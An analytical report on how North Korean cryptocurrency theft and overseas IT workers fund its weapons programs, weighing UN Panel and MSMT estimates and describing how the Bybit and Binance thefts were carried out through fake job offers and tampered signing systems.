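# North Korean cyber theft as a source of money for weapons programs

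## North Korea's weapons programs, the sanctions on them, and the turn to cyber theft

North Korea steals cryptocurrency from companies around the world. It also places its citizens in foreign technology jobs under false identities, and they send their pay home. The UN Security Council bars the country from having nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction or ballistic missiles, and since 2006 it has used sanctions to try to cut off the money for them. The UN's Panel of Experts monitored those sanctions from 2009 until its mandate lapsed in April 2024. Eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October to continue the work outside the UN. Both bodies concluded that the proceeds of cyber theft help to pay for the weapons.

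### The weapons

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and has kept making warheads since. Estimates of its stockpile differ by a factor of two. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put it at about 60 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier, according to 메트로신문's *北 핵탄두 1년 새 10개 늘어 60개 추정* (2026). In August 2026, South Korea's defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, gave lawmakers an estimate of 80 to 120, a day after President Trump had put the number at 57, as reported in CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026). Even 120 would be under 1% of the 12,187 warheads worldwide in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

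Outsiders cannot count North Korea's warheads, and international inspectors have no access to its nuclear sites. Analysts instead estimate how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the country has made and how much goes into each weapon. These estimates are so imprecise that a few hundred million extra dollars a year could considerably speed up the growth of the arsenal without a detectable change in them.

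North Korea makes its nuclear material domestically. Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, ordered an "exponential" increase in warhead production in 2022. State media showed him touring uranium enrichment sites in September 2024 and January 2025. The reactor at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, ran for most of 2024. These details come from MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), which also counts roughly 150 ballistic missile launches between 2019 and April 2025. Some were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have enough range to reach the United States. North Korea launched the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 three times in 2023 and the newer Hwasong-19 in 2024. Crews can store a solid-fuel missile ready to fire, but they usually have to fuel a liquid-fuel missile shortly before launch, when satellites may spot it.

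Testing continued through 2026. In September North Korea fired what was probably a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Kim called it an "incurable headache" for the country's adversaries, according to CBS News' *North Korea's Kim Jong Un lauds apparent hypersonic missile test* (2026). In early November state media announced a strike drill with a long-range cruise missile, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korea says test-fired new air defense missile system, long-range cruise missile* (2026). Later that month Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*, found signs in satellite images of a ground test of a long-range missile engine.

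### What the sanctions cut off

Between October 2006 and December 2017, the Security Council adopted ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea, all binding on UN member states. The early ones dealt mainly with arms and weapons parts. From 2016 the Council targeted the economy as a whole, mostly through three resolutions.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2270 in March 2016, after North Korea carried out a nuclear test in January and launched a rocket in February. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2016) includes the full text. The resolution banned exports of coal, iron, iron ore, gold, titanium ore, vanadium ore and rare earth minerals. Countries could still buy coal and iron if the sale served only "livelihood purposes" and raised no money for weapons. This exemption did not last, and by the end of 2017 the Council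 was calling North Korea's coal exports illicit.

Resolution 2270 also gave governments 90 days to close North Korean bank branches on their territory and to end correspondent relationships, in which one bank holds accounts and makes payments on behalf of another. A bank in Pyongyang with no correspondents abroad has no ordinary way to pay a foreign supplier in dollars. The resolution froze the foreign assets of any North Korean government or party body with ties to the weapons programs. It also put the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency, which runs its most capable hacking units, on the sanctions list. The freeze covers "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible", which MSMT reads as including stolen cryptocurrency.

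The United Nations adopted *Resolution 2375 (2017)* in September 2017, days after North Korea's sixth nuclear test. It banned textile exports, new work permits for North Koreans abroad, and joint ventures with North Korean partners, and it limited oil deliveries.

Resolution 2397, which the Security Council adopted in December 2017 after another long-range missile launch, went furthest. It capped deliveries to North Korea at 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum and 4 million barrels of crude oil a year. It banned North Korean exports of food, machinery, electrical equipment, wood and ships, as well as shipments to North Korea of industrial machinery, vehicles, iron, steel and other metals. It also gave countries 24 months to send home every North Korean earning income on their territory. Since that deadline passed in December 2019, employing a North Korean programmer abroad has violated sanctions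 even if the programmer steals nothing.

The preamble to Resolution 2397 also contains the reasoning that people now apply to cyber theft. In the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017), the Council acknowledges that income from trade and overseas workers contributes to the nuclear and missile programs, but does not say how much. The Council was treating any large source of foreign income as a source of weapons money, and on that view it makes little difference whether the income comes from coal or a hacked exchange.

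All ten UN Security Council sanctions resolutions remain in force, but enforcement has weakened. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) reports that in 2024 Russia delivered far more refined oil to North Korea than the cap allows, maintained correspondent banking with it and employed North Korean workers. Russia also vetoed the renewal of the UN Panel of Experts in March 2024, while the Panel was investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia.

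### Why foreign currency in particular

North Korea can pay its own soldiers, miners and engineers in won, or order them to work. Hardly anyone outside the country accepts won, so to buy anything abroad it needs dollars, Chinese yuan or something the seller can exchange for them.

The weapons programs need some of those imports. North Korea has to buy most of its oil, and it also needs electronics, as well as metals such as copper for ammunition. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines weapons recovered from battlefields, found recently made foreign components in North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine. MSMT takes these components as a sign that North Korea is still evading sanctions by buying foreign parts through third-party distributors.

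Sanctions make supplies for the weapons programs more expensive, because a buyer who cannot order openly has to pay brokers, forgers and ship captains on top of the price of the goods. So after 2017 North Korea probably needed more foreign currency for the same purchases, just as it was losing legal ways to earn it.

Besides weapons, the government spends foreign currency on food, civilian fuel and luxury goods for the elite. When the Security Council adopted Resolution 2397, it cited a UN finding that 41% of the population was undernourished. Extra dollars could go to any of these purposes, so a successful theft does not necessarily pay for more weapons.

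### From banks to cryptocurrency

North Korean hackers first targeted banks. In February 2016 they broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to instruct each other to move money. They tried to steal close to $1 billion, but most of the orders never went through, and they got away with $81 million. Electronic bank theft is vulnerable because the money has to pass through other banks, where a clerk can query a payment and a government can order its return.

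MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) reports that between 2016 and 2017, after other units had succeeded against banks and SWIFT, the Reconnaissance General Bureau formed a specialized team to steal cryptocurrency. MSMT's source for the team's founding is unpublished information from member governments, so outsiders cannot check the date. Analysts now treat the team as two groups. One is TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for the hackers it blames for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and for the more recent Binance theft. Lim's *A look at North Korea's formidable hacking powers* (2026) calls the Binance theft the biggest crypto theft ever, by most accounts.

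MSMT gives two reasons for North Korea's turn to cyber theft. Sanctions and a worsening economy had left the country short of money, and the cryptocurrency industry was growing fast with little regulation and poor security. The second reason probably deserves more weight than it usually gets. The Bangladesh theft came a month before Resolution 2270, so North Korea was already stealing electronically when the toughest sanctions arrived, though they may well have made it steal more.

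A cryptocurrency, such as bitcoin or ether, is digital money with no central bank or company keeping the accounts. Thousands of computers hold copies of one shared list of transactions, the *blockchain*, which anyone can read. The list shows amounts, times and addresses (strings of characters that work like account numbers) but no names.

To spend coins from an address, a person needs its private key, a long secret number. Anyone who has the key can move the coins, and no one can reverse the payment. A *wallet* is the software or device that stores keys. A *hot* wallet keeps them on a computer connected to the internet, which is convenient but risky. A *cold* wallet keeps them offline, so a thief generally has to fool the people who approve transfers.

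An *exchange* is a company where customers trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other coins. Many customers leave their coins there in wallets the company controls, so a few keys can control billions of dollars at a single exchange. A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency that holds a steady value against an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. The best known is Tether's USDT. Unlike bitcoin, a stablecoin has an issuer, which can often freeze coins at a given address.

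Cryptocurrency theft has a big advantage over theft through SWIFT, because nobody can cancel the transfer once it has happened. But everyone can watch the coins move, for years if necessary, and the thief still has to find somebody willing to exchange them for money that a supplier will take.

### From hacking to weapons

The claim that cyber theft pays for weapons is really a chain of five links:

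1. Skill. North Korea has people who can break into an exchange, or who can pass a job interview as someone else.
2. Stolen money. They get hold of cryptocurrency or wages.
3. Spendable currency. Launderers turn the proceeds into dollars, yuan or another form of money that sellers accept.
4. Purchases. The government buys parts, materials, fuel or services with it.
5. Weapons. Those purchases lead to more or better warheads and missiles than the country would otherwise have had.

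Money can be lost at every step between a theft and the weapons programs. If, to use made-up numbers, launderers and losses take a fifth of a haul and a third of the rest goes to weapons purchases that would not have happened otherwise, then $100 million stolen adds about $27 million to the programs. That result changes a lot if either number changes. Even money that reaches a program may not advance it, because a program short of engineers or test sites can't fix that by spending more on parts.

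The links also don't always come in this order. MSMT found North Korean officials using stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and copper, without first converting them to cash. North Korean units also help the weapons programs by hacking defense companies to steal designs. This is espionage, and the case for it should be judged separately from the case that stolen money funds weapons.

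Whether stolen money reaches North Korea's weapons programs also matters to people who assess AI models. They try to measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than with the other tools they have. They start from a *threat model*, an account of who would cause a harm, by what steps and with what help. AI developers' safety policies also set *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which a developer must put stronger safeguards in place. In the typical threat model for weapons of mass destruction, the AI helps someone with the science or engineering of the weapon. North Korea already has nuclear engineers. In its case, the AI would help a hacker or a fake job applicant bring in money that could later pay for weapons. If much of that money reaches the weapons programs, a model that makes North Korean hackers more productive also helps the nuclear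 program a little, even if it refuses every question about nuclear physics. Whether that should count toward a weapons threshold, a hacking threshold or both depends on how much of the money reaches the programs.

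## What UN and allied sanctions monitors found

The best-known estimates of how much hacking contributes to North Korea's weapons programs have come from the UN Panel of Experts and, since 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Both got their most important cyber evidence from governments, and much of it was intelligence that those governments never published. The weight an estimate deserves therefore depends on who supplied it and what the investigators could check themselves.

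### How the Panel worked

The Security Council created the Panel in 2009 to advise the committee of Council members that oversees the sanctions. The UN Secretary-General appointed its experts, eight of them from 2013 on, each a specialist in a field such as nuclear technology, missiles, shipping or finance. They came from the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), Japan, South Korea and one other country. They reported twice a year on how well governments were carrying out the sanctions.

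The Panel could not search premises or compel anyone to answer. Its experts sent questions to governments, banks and shipping companies, many of which ignored them. They studied satellite images and company records, and examined seized cargo when a government let them. Their working rule was to prefer documents and first-hand observation, and otherwise to look for several independent sources.

Coal smuggling suits that method because a ship has an owner and a route, and a photograph can show it somewhere it shouldn't be. Cyber theft is harder to attribute. Anyone can follow the coins, but the proof of who took them is often in intelligence files that a government won't hand over. In such cases the Panel printed the claim and attributed it to "a Member State". According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, the Panel's last report drew on contributions from unidentified UN members and other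 sources.

The Panel also worked by consensus, so a Chinese, a Russian and an American expert normally all had to accept a text before it went to the Council. This gives weight to the Panel's own findings, since even experts whose governments disliked them had accepted them. It adds much less weight to claims the Panel attributed to a government, because the experts only had to agree that the government had made the claim. The need for consensus also exposed the reports to pressure. In 2018 Nikki Haley, then the US ambassador to the UN, accused Russia of getting the Panel to water down its account of Russian violations.

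### The Panel's estimates from 2019 to 2024

| Panel report | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Up to $2 billion | Everything up to 2019 | Thefts from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| 2021 | $316.4 million | 2019 to November 2020 | Cryptocurrency |
| 2022 | More than $50 million | 2020 to mid-2021 | Cryptocurrency from at least three exchanges |
| 2023 | $630 million, or more than $1 billion | 2022 | Cryptocurrency |
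| 2024 | About $3 billion | 2017 to 2023 | 58 suspected attacks on cryptocurrency companies |

The $2 billion figure is a running total that includes bank thefts like the one in Bangladesh. The $316.4 million figure covers 23 months of cryptocurrency theft and came from a single government, so the lower number does not mean that North Korea was stealing less.

South Korea estimated North Korea's cyber theft in 2022 at $630 million, while a cybersecurity company put it at more than $1 billion. The Panel could not determine which estimate was closer. It thought that swings in cryptocurrency prices had probably affected both, and noted that 2022 was a record year by either estimate.

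The most repeated figure is $3 billion, but the Panel described the 58 attacks behind it as suspected and said it was still investigating them. The figure is also a gross amount, the market value of the stolen coins at the time of theft, and North Korea could spend less than that. Even specialists can miss this distinction. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an analysis on a website devoted to North Korea, says that the country "netted" about $3 billion.

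### Where the 50% and the 40% come from

The Panel's last report (S/2024/215) is dated 7 March 2024. The UN Security Council 1718 Committee (2024), which the Panel served, presented it to governments at an open briefing on 20 March. Most accounts of North Korean hacking now cite two percentages from the report.

One unnamed member state told the Panel that North Korea's malicious cyber activities "generate approximately 50% of its foreign currency income" and fund its weapons programs. DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* quotes this statement. A second unnamed state told the Panel that illicit cyber activity funds 40% of North Korea's programs for weapons of mass destruction.

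The two percentages have different denominators. The 50% is a share of all the foreign currency North Korea earns, so it would be the same even if none of the stolen money went to weapons. The 40% is a share of what the weapons programs cost. That could mean their total cost, including wages and materials that North Korea pays for in won, or only the part that needs foreign currency. The same amount of stolen money would be a much larger share of the foreign currency part than of the total.

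The 40% figure requires estimates of the weapons budget and of how much cyber income went into it. North Korea publishes neither, and the Panel reported the percentage without them. The Panel was looking at 17 thefts in 2023 worth about $750 million. If that was North Korea's whole cyber income for the year, the first state's figure implies that the country earned $1.5 billion in foreign currency from all sources. The second state's figure implies that the weapons programs cost just under $1.9 billion if North Korea spent all the stolen money on them, or about $940 million if it spent half.

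The Panel did not calculate either percentage or test the method behind it. It is unclear whether the two states reached their figures separately or from shared intelligence. The Block's *UN says half of North Korea’s foreign currency gains came from hacks* notes that the 50% matches what a senior Biden administration official had reportedly said the previous June. The unnamed state may well have been the United States, in which case the UN figure does not confirm the American one.

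Some coverage dropped the caveats on these numbers. The Block, relaying South Korea's Yonhap news agency, presents the 40% as a finding of the UN report. 38 North is more careful and describes both percentages as what "some member states apparently believe". The percentages support little more than the conclusion that two governments with access to intelligence thought cyber income was very large relative to North Korea's other income and to its weapons spending. An error of ten points in either direction would not be surprising.

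### The veto and the new team

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have extended the Panel's mandate for another year. Thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained. The mandate expired on 30 April.

Russia argued that the sanctions no longer fitted the situation and should expire unless the Council renewed them each year. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said the Panel had been reduced to reprinting biased Western information. China supported the idea of an expiry date. Critics of the veto replied that Russia was protecting itself from the Panel's inquiry into Russian arms imports. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to smashing a security camera to avoid getting caught.

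Russia's complaint about sources has some merit for the 50% and 40% figures, but it is a poor reason to abolish the Panel, which had a Russian member who could object to any sentence. Without the Panel, Russia and China also lost their say in what the monitors publish.

Eleven states founded MSMT that October: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its first report, MSMT wrote that the veto had left the world without an effective way to monitor the sanctions and had undermined a system that Russia itself used to uphold. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, issued with the October 2025 report on cyber theft, the members asked the Security Council to restore the old monitoring body. The UN committee has meanwhile continued without any experts. It also had no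 chair in the spring of 2026, according to the *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council.

MSMT does not need Chinese or Russian consent, so it can be blunter. Its October 2025 report names Chinese banks, traders and companies at length. But its members are all American allies or partners, and none has a reason to challenge a weak claim about North Korea. Readers often overlook the difference between MSMT and the UN monitors. Greig (2026), in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, mistakenly calls the October 2025 report a UN document.

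MSMT based its cyber report on its members' intelligence and private research, some of it done for the report by companies such as Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. MSMT says it corroborated the content against multiple sources and has high confidence in it. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations. Many of the report's statements about thefts cite a company, an indictment or a news story as well as a government, but many about what happens inside North Korea cite only "MSMT Participating State information", so an outsider can't tell whether the information came from one government or eleven.

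Governments outside MSMT have acted on a few of its claims. Greig reports that Argentina froze some assets and opened an investigation into a woman who allegedly laundered pay for North Korean IT workers. Pakistan brought a case against an alleged forger, and Vietnam and Laos took steps that MSMT considered meaningful. These cases concern people who helped the workers abroad, so they support the report's account of that help much more than its account of how Pyongyang spends the money.

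### One third of foreign currency in 2024

MSMT found that cryptocurrency theft brought in about one third of North Korea's total foreign currency revenue in 2024. Unlike the Panel, MSMT gave some explanation of its percentage, which is based on the amount stolen, before losses in laundering and conversion to cash. The thefts totaled at least $1.19 billion, about 50% more than in 2023. MSMT counted only the 31 thefts that its members could attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty.

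Theft's share of North Korea's foreign currency income was still smaller in 2024 than in 2023, because the country earned more from arms sales to Russia and other business there. MSMT thinks North Korea probably earned more foreign currency in 2024 than it did before the toughest sanctions arrived in 2016 and 2017. Theft is one of two large new sources of that money, along with business with Russia.

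If the $1.19 billion in thefts was a third of North Korea's foreign currency income, the total was about $3.6 billion. MSMT also writes that thefts and "billions" of dollars' worth of arms sales to Russia together made up most of the total. Arms sales of $2 billion would leave about $400 million for everything else, including coal, seafood and the pay of workers abroad. MSMT later put workers' earnings alone at $450 million or more for 2025. Russia may have paid for some of the weapons in oil, food or technology, which would not count as foreign currency, or the one-third figure may be rounded.

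The gross total also overstates what the thieves gained. MSMT's list for 2024 includes $290 million from PlayDapp, a gaming platform, nearly a quarter of the year's total. The hackers there created more new game tokens than had previously been in circulation, and they could never have sold them at anything like the market price. Leaving PlayDapp out lowers the share from a third to a little over a quarter, before subtracting any laundering costs.

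The Panel's 50% and MSMT's one third don't measure the same thing, so the gap between them doesn't show that dependence on hacking fell by 17 points. The 50% covers "cyberactivities", which could include ransom payments and perhaps IT workers' pay, while the one third covers only cryptocurrency thefts. If thefts did make up half of the revenue in 2023, then revenue from everything else tripled in a year, from about $0.8 billion to $2.4 billion. Trade with Russia might explain that increase, but a difference in counting is at least as plausible.

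MSMT counted at least $1.65 billion in thefts from January to September 2025, most of it from Bybit. In January 2026, the US State Department said North Korea had stolen another $400 million since the report came out, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Calculating a percentage for 2025 would require an equally good estimate of what Russia paid that year.

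MSMT's later report on ordinary labor, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published in September, estimates that North Korean workers abroad earned between $450 million and $800 million for the government in 2025. It estimates that there are between 35,600 and 101,280 of these workers. They work in at least 17 countries, most of them in China, and the government confiscates 80 to 90% of their wages.

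MSMT's method was a little more open this time. It told 35 countries in advance what it would publish about them and included their replies where they added something new. It acknowledged that it could not independently verify all the media reports it used. The earnings still give a sense of scale. Tens of thousands of people working all year brought in perhaps half as much as a few hacking teams took from Bybit in a day, before laundering costs.

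### Who the hackers and programmers work for

None of these percentages shows money reaching a weapons program. MSMT's best evidence of that is its finding that nearly all of North Korea's hacking units and IT teams answer to bodies the UN has sanctioned for their part in the weapons programs.

| Body | Role | Hackers or IT workers under it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance General Bureau | Foreign intelligence, with front companies that trade arms | The most capable hacking units, including TraderTraitor |
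| Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry | Runs the nuclear weapons program day to day, including Yongbyon | IT teams in the Chinese cities of Shenyang and Dandong |
| Munitions Industry Department | Key parts of the ballistic missile program, and oversight of the nuclear program | More IT companies than any other body, mostly through its 313 General Bureau |
| Second Academy of Natural Sciences | Develops missiles and probably nuclear weapons | IT workers in Laos |
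| Ministry of National Defense | The military, including an arms-trading bureau | IT teams in Russia, China, Laos and Tanzania |
| Office 39 | Raises and manages money for the leadership | At least one IT team in Dandong |

The clearest case is the atomic energy ministry, which runs the reactor at Yongbyon and also rents out programmers. The Panel reported in 2020 that the ministry ran IT teams to earn foreign currency, so MSMT is not the only source for this link. MSMT added the names of the office in charge and the company that office uses, Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation.

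Ryugyong Technology Company sends IT workers to China on behalf of a bureau of the Munitions Industry Department. According to one MSMT member, it is also directly involved in buying materials there for the weapons programs, including drone components. If so, it could pay suppliers from the account that receives the workers' wages, without sending the money to Pyongyang and waiting for a budget. MSMT has not published an example of such a payment.

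Still, an organization's place on a chart doesn't show how it spends its money. MSMT writes that the parent bodies use at least a portion of their IT teams' earnings for their own activities, such as weapons development, domestic construction projects and consumer goods. That portion could be almost any size. The state might also give less money to a ministry that earns more for itself, in which case the weapons program would gain nothing overall.

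The organizational link to the weapons programs is also weakest for the group that steals the most. TraderTraitor stole about $2.58 billion of the $2.84 billion that MSMT counted between January 2024 and September 2025, and it belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency that does not design warheads. A haul of $1.5 billion is presumably far more than the agency needs. Somebody higher up decides where the rest goes, and MSMT says little about how. One MSMT member believes that Kim Jong Un probably has a direct line to the hacking units for major operations. If so, Kim likely has a say in how the country spends the money. Weapons rank very high among his priorities, but they compete with others.

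A few hacking and IT teams report to bodies with no obvious weapons role, such as the Ministry of State Security, the secret police. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) could not confirm who controls two other groups of hackers.

### Paying with stablecoins

North Korean arms officials have been making deals directly in the stablecoin USDT since at least 2023, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). They therefore don't need a broker to convert cryptocurrency into cash or a courier to carry the cash across a border.

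The report gives these examples:

- In 2025 a purchasing agent planned to buy an armored vehicle for nearly $1 million in USDT.
- In 2024 the same agent tried to sell several tons of gold for about $300 million in USDT.
- In January 2025 another official sold military radios and ground radar to a customer in Laos, who paid partly in USDT.
- In late 2024 the 221 General Bureau, the country's main arms dealer, had a contract to sell shoulder-fired air defense missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in USDT.
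- In 2024 a North Korean company tried to pay for Russian fuel in USDT.

In three of the five examples, North Korea was the seller and was to receive the stablecoins. The other two were purchases, which MSMT describes as plans or attempts. Only the sale in Laos clearly went through. None of the five involves a part for a nuclear weapon or a ballistic missile. The examples are good evidence that North Korea's arms traders are comfortable using cryptocurrency, but they do not show that the traders spent stolen coins.

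In one case, stolen coins did reach an arms trader. In March 2022 hackers took more than $600 million from Axie Infinity, which MSMT describes as a Vietnamese company. A Cambodia-based representative of Green Pine, a North Korean arms-trading company under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, controlled accounts holding part of the proceeds. The representative may only have been helping to launder them, but this is the closest any public monitoring report comes to showing that a sanctioned weapons dealer held identifiable stolen money.

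USDT is also risky for the buyers. MSMT notes that Tether cooperates with law enforcement, so an arms dealer who keeps a large balance in USDT could suddenly have it frozen.

### Stealing designs

Hacking can also help the weapons programs by providing technical information. MSMT reports that North Korean units target defense, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organizations around the world to get it. The main unit belongs to Office 970 of the Reconnaissance General Bureau. A group in another of the Bureau's research centers has targeted aerospace and defense companies since about 2019.

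For weapons designers, a stolen drawing or test result may be worth more than the money to buy parts, because it can save years of failed experiments. With stolen data, there is also no question of what else the government might have spent the money on. But monitors who learn that hackers copied a file seldom know whether North Korean engineers opened it or already knew what was in it. MSMT says that units often pursue intellectual property that would further the missile and nuclear programs, but this describes only the units' aims.

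Some of the same hackers also seek money. In 2024 a North Korean group stole proprietary information from a US aerospace company and demanded 100 bitcoin for its return. Hackers also offered NASA data to a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that year. An attack on a defense company is therefore not always espionage, and analysts who count every such attack as help for the missile program will overcount.

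### Denials and objections

North Korea denies the accusations. In November 2026 it called the FBI's accusation over the Binance theft "a trite provocation", according to BNN Bloomberg's *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (2026). The United States responded by asking for international cooperation against North Korean hacking, according to The Korea Herald's *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). North Korea would have reason to deny the thefts whether or not it committed them, so its denials are weak evidence either way.

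In January 2026, North Korean state media called MSMT's activities "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. After the report on overseas workers, North Korea called MSMT a US-backed "ghost group" that unlawfully interferes in its economic relations, according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026). The Security Council never gave MSMT a mandate, and MSMT lacks the standing to demand answers. But MSMT does not impose sanctions, and governments need no mandate to publish information about violations of the Council's resolutions, as it does.

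In late October 2026, eleven states and the European Union again backed the monitoring and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activity and overseas labor. A North Korean foreign ministry spokesperson replied that pressure would not change the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

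Russia still wants the sanctions revised. Deputy foreign minister Andrei Rudenko called them open-ended and inhumane in September 2026, according to Vedomosti's *МИД РФ* (2026). The humanitarian concern is serious in a country with so much hunger, but it concerns whether the sanctions are wise and does not affect the evidence on cyber theft.

China could do more than any other government to test that evidence. The October 2025 report describes at least fifteen Chinese banks that North Korea used to launder money from thefts or IT work. MSMT members say that since 2023 they have given Beijing names, identity documents and bank account numbers for several traders who turned stolen cryptocurrency into cash. Chinese investigators could trace where the money went from those accounts. According to MSMT, China did not indicate that it took any action.

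## How the largest thefts were carried out

The amount stolen is visible on the blockchain, but only the victim holds the computer logs that show how the hackers got in. Some victims publish what they find, usually with help from security firms they have hired. According to these accounts, the two largest thefts, from Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026, each took weeks or months and relied on a fake job offer. The hackers got the companies' own staff or systems to approve the transfers, and investigators have not reported a stolen private key in either case.

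### Bybit, February 2025

Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, kept much of its ether in a cold wallet. Several people had to approve each transfer out of it, so that no single careless or dishonest employee could empty it. They prepared and approved the transfers through a website run by a supplier called Safe.

The hackers first attacked Safe. In early February, a supposed recruiter got one of its developers to open a programming project that contained malware. From the developer's computer, the hackers used sessions that were already logged in to enter the cloud account that hosted Safe's website. They then altered the site's code so that it worked normally for every customer except Bybit.

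On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff started a routine transfer on a website whose code the hackers had altered. The website showed the signers the amount and destination they expected, but it sent their signing devices a different transaction, which gave the hackers control of the wallet. The devices could display the real transaction only as code that few people can read, and the signers approved it. The hackers took ether and related tokens worth nearly $1.5 billion. About two minutes later they restored the website's original code.

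Bybit's safeguard depended on several people checking a transfer independently, but they all read the same altered page, so two or three more signers would have made no difference.

TraderTraitor had used a similar approach nine months earlier against DMM, a Japanese exchange that lost bitcoin worth $308 million. The FBI (2024), working with Japan's National Police Agency and a US Defense Department cyber crime center, found that someone posing as a recruiter had sent a pre-employment test to an employee of the company that made DMM's wallet software. The hackers later impersonated that employee and probably tampered with a genuine transfer request from DMM.

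### Binance, October 2026

Binance, the world's largest exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. In an incident report published five days later, it dated the start of the operation to June.

That month an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search ad and installed a fake developer tool, according to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

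In September the attackers approached another Binance engineer, who was looking for a new job. A supposed project director at a company that did not exist messaged him through a recruitment platform, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). A fake human resources officer interviewed him and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win his trust. He also had a video call with the supposed chief executive. The interviewers then asked him to download a programming test, and he did so on his work computer. Binance's security software did not detect the malware in the test.

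On 20 October the hackers used the job seeker's laptop to get into an internal AI tool, and through that tool they took over the computers of two engineers who worked on wallets. One was the engineer they had tricked in June, and his new computer held a credential for installing programs on Binance's servers. On the evening of 29 October the hackers used this credential to run a program that got Binance's wallet-signing service to approve transfers.

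At 20:05 UTC five hot wallets began sending out XRP, a widely traded cryptocurrency. Within four minutes the hackers had 233 million XRP, as well as coins on two other blockchains. This first wave was worth almost $400 million (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). Binance had started to investigate when the hackers also took $1.4 billion in bitcoin and made about 50 other transactions. The total reached $6.34 billion, of which other companies later helped to freeze about $2.85 billion.

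More than nine-tenths of the loss came after the first wave had set off Binance's alarms. The company said it lost time because it had no procedure ready for revoking the hackers' access and had to devise one on the spot. A rehearsed emergency stop might have saved most of the money.

### A few large hauls make up most of the total

Most North Korean thefts are far smaller than the largest few. The three largest of the 31 thefts that MSMT counted in 2024 (DMM, PlayDapp and the Indian exchange WazirX) made up about 70% of the $1.19 billion total. The other 28 averaged less than $13 million each. The Bybit theft alone accounted for about half of the total amount stolen that MSMT counted between January 2024 and September 2025.

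The Binance theft was larger still. The hackers took a gross amount of about $6 billion in one night. That is about as much as the total for 2017 to 2025, which comes to a little over $6 billion when the Panel's figure for 2017 to 2023, MSMT's for 2024 and the State Department's for 2025 are added together.

Yearly totals therefore depend heavily on whether one or two operations succeed, and they are a poor measure of how many hackers North Korea has or how skilled they are. The year 2026 might have looked quieter than 2025 if Binance had caught the September infection as it caught the one in June, even with no change on the North Korean side.

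Failed attempts cost the hackers little compared with what a success brings in. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, including fake job offers, tampered browser extensions and malicious video-call software. If those 57 and the successful operation were the whole effort against Binance, each attempt brought in about $109 million on average, before subtracting frozen funds and laundering costs. The average for all the hackers' work would be lower, since Binance is the richest target and they also fail at many other companies. Still, the large payoff explains why they keep trying, and why anything that makes attempts cheaper or slightly more likely to succeed could be worth a lot to them.

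Doubling the number of attempts would probably not produce twice as many thefts on this scale. Few companies hold billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and after a major theft the others have good reason to check for the same weakness.

### Patience, deception and technical skill

| Stage | Bybit | Binance | What it mostly took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Fake recruiter approaches a supplier's developer | Fake developer tool, then a fake job with several interviews | Deception and patience |
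| Staying unnoticed | Altered website works normally for other customers | Malware that security software misses | Technical skill |
| Reaching the wallets | Borrowed login sessions at the supplier | Internal AI tool, then a wallet engineer's credential | Technical skill and knowledge of the company |
| Getting approval | People sign a disguised transaction | Signing service approves the hackers' transfers | Specialized technical skill |
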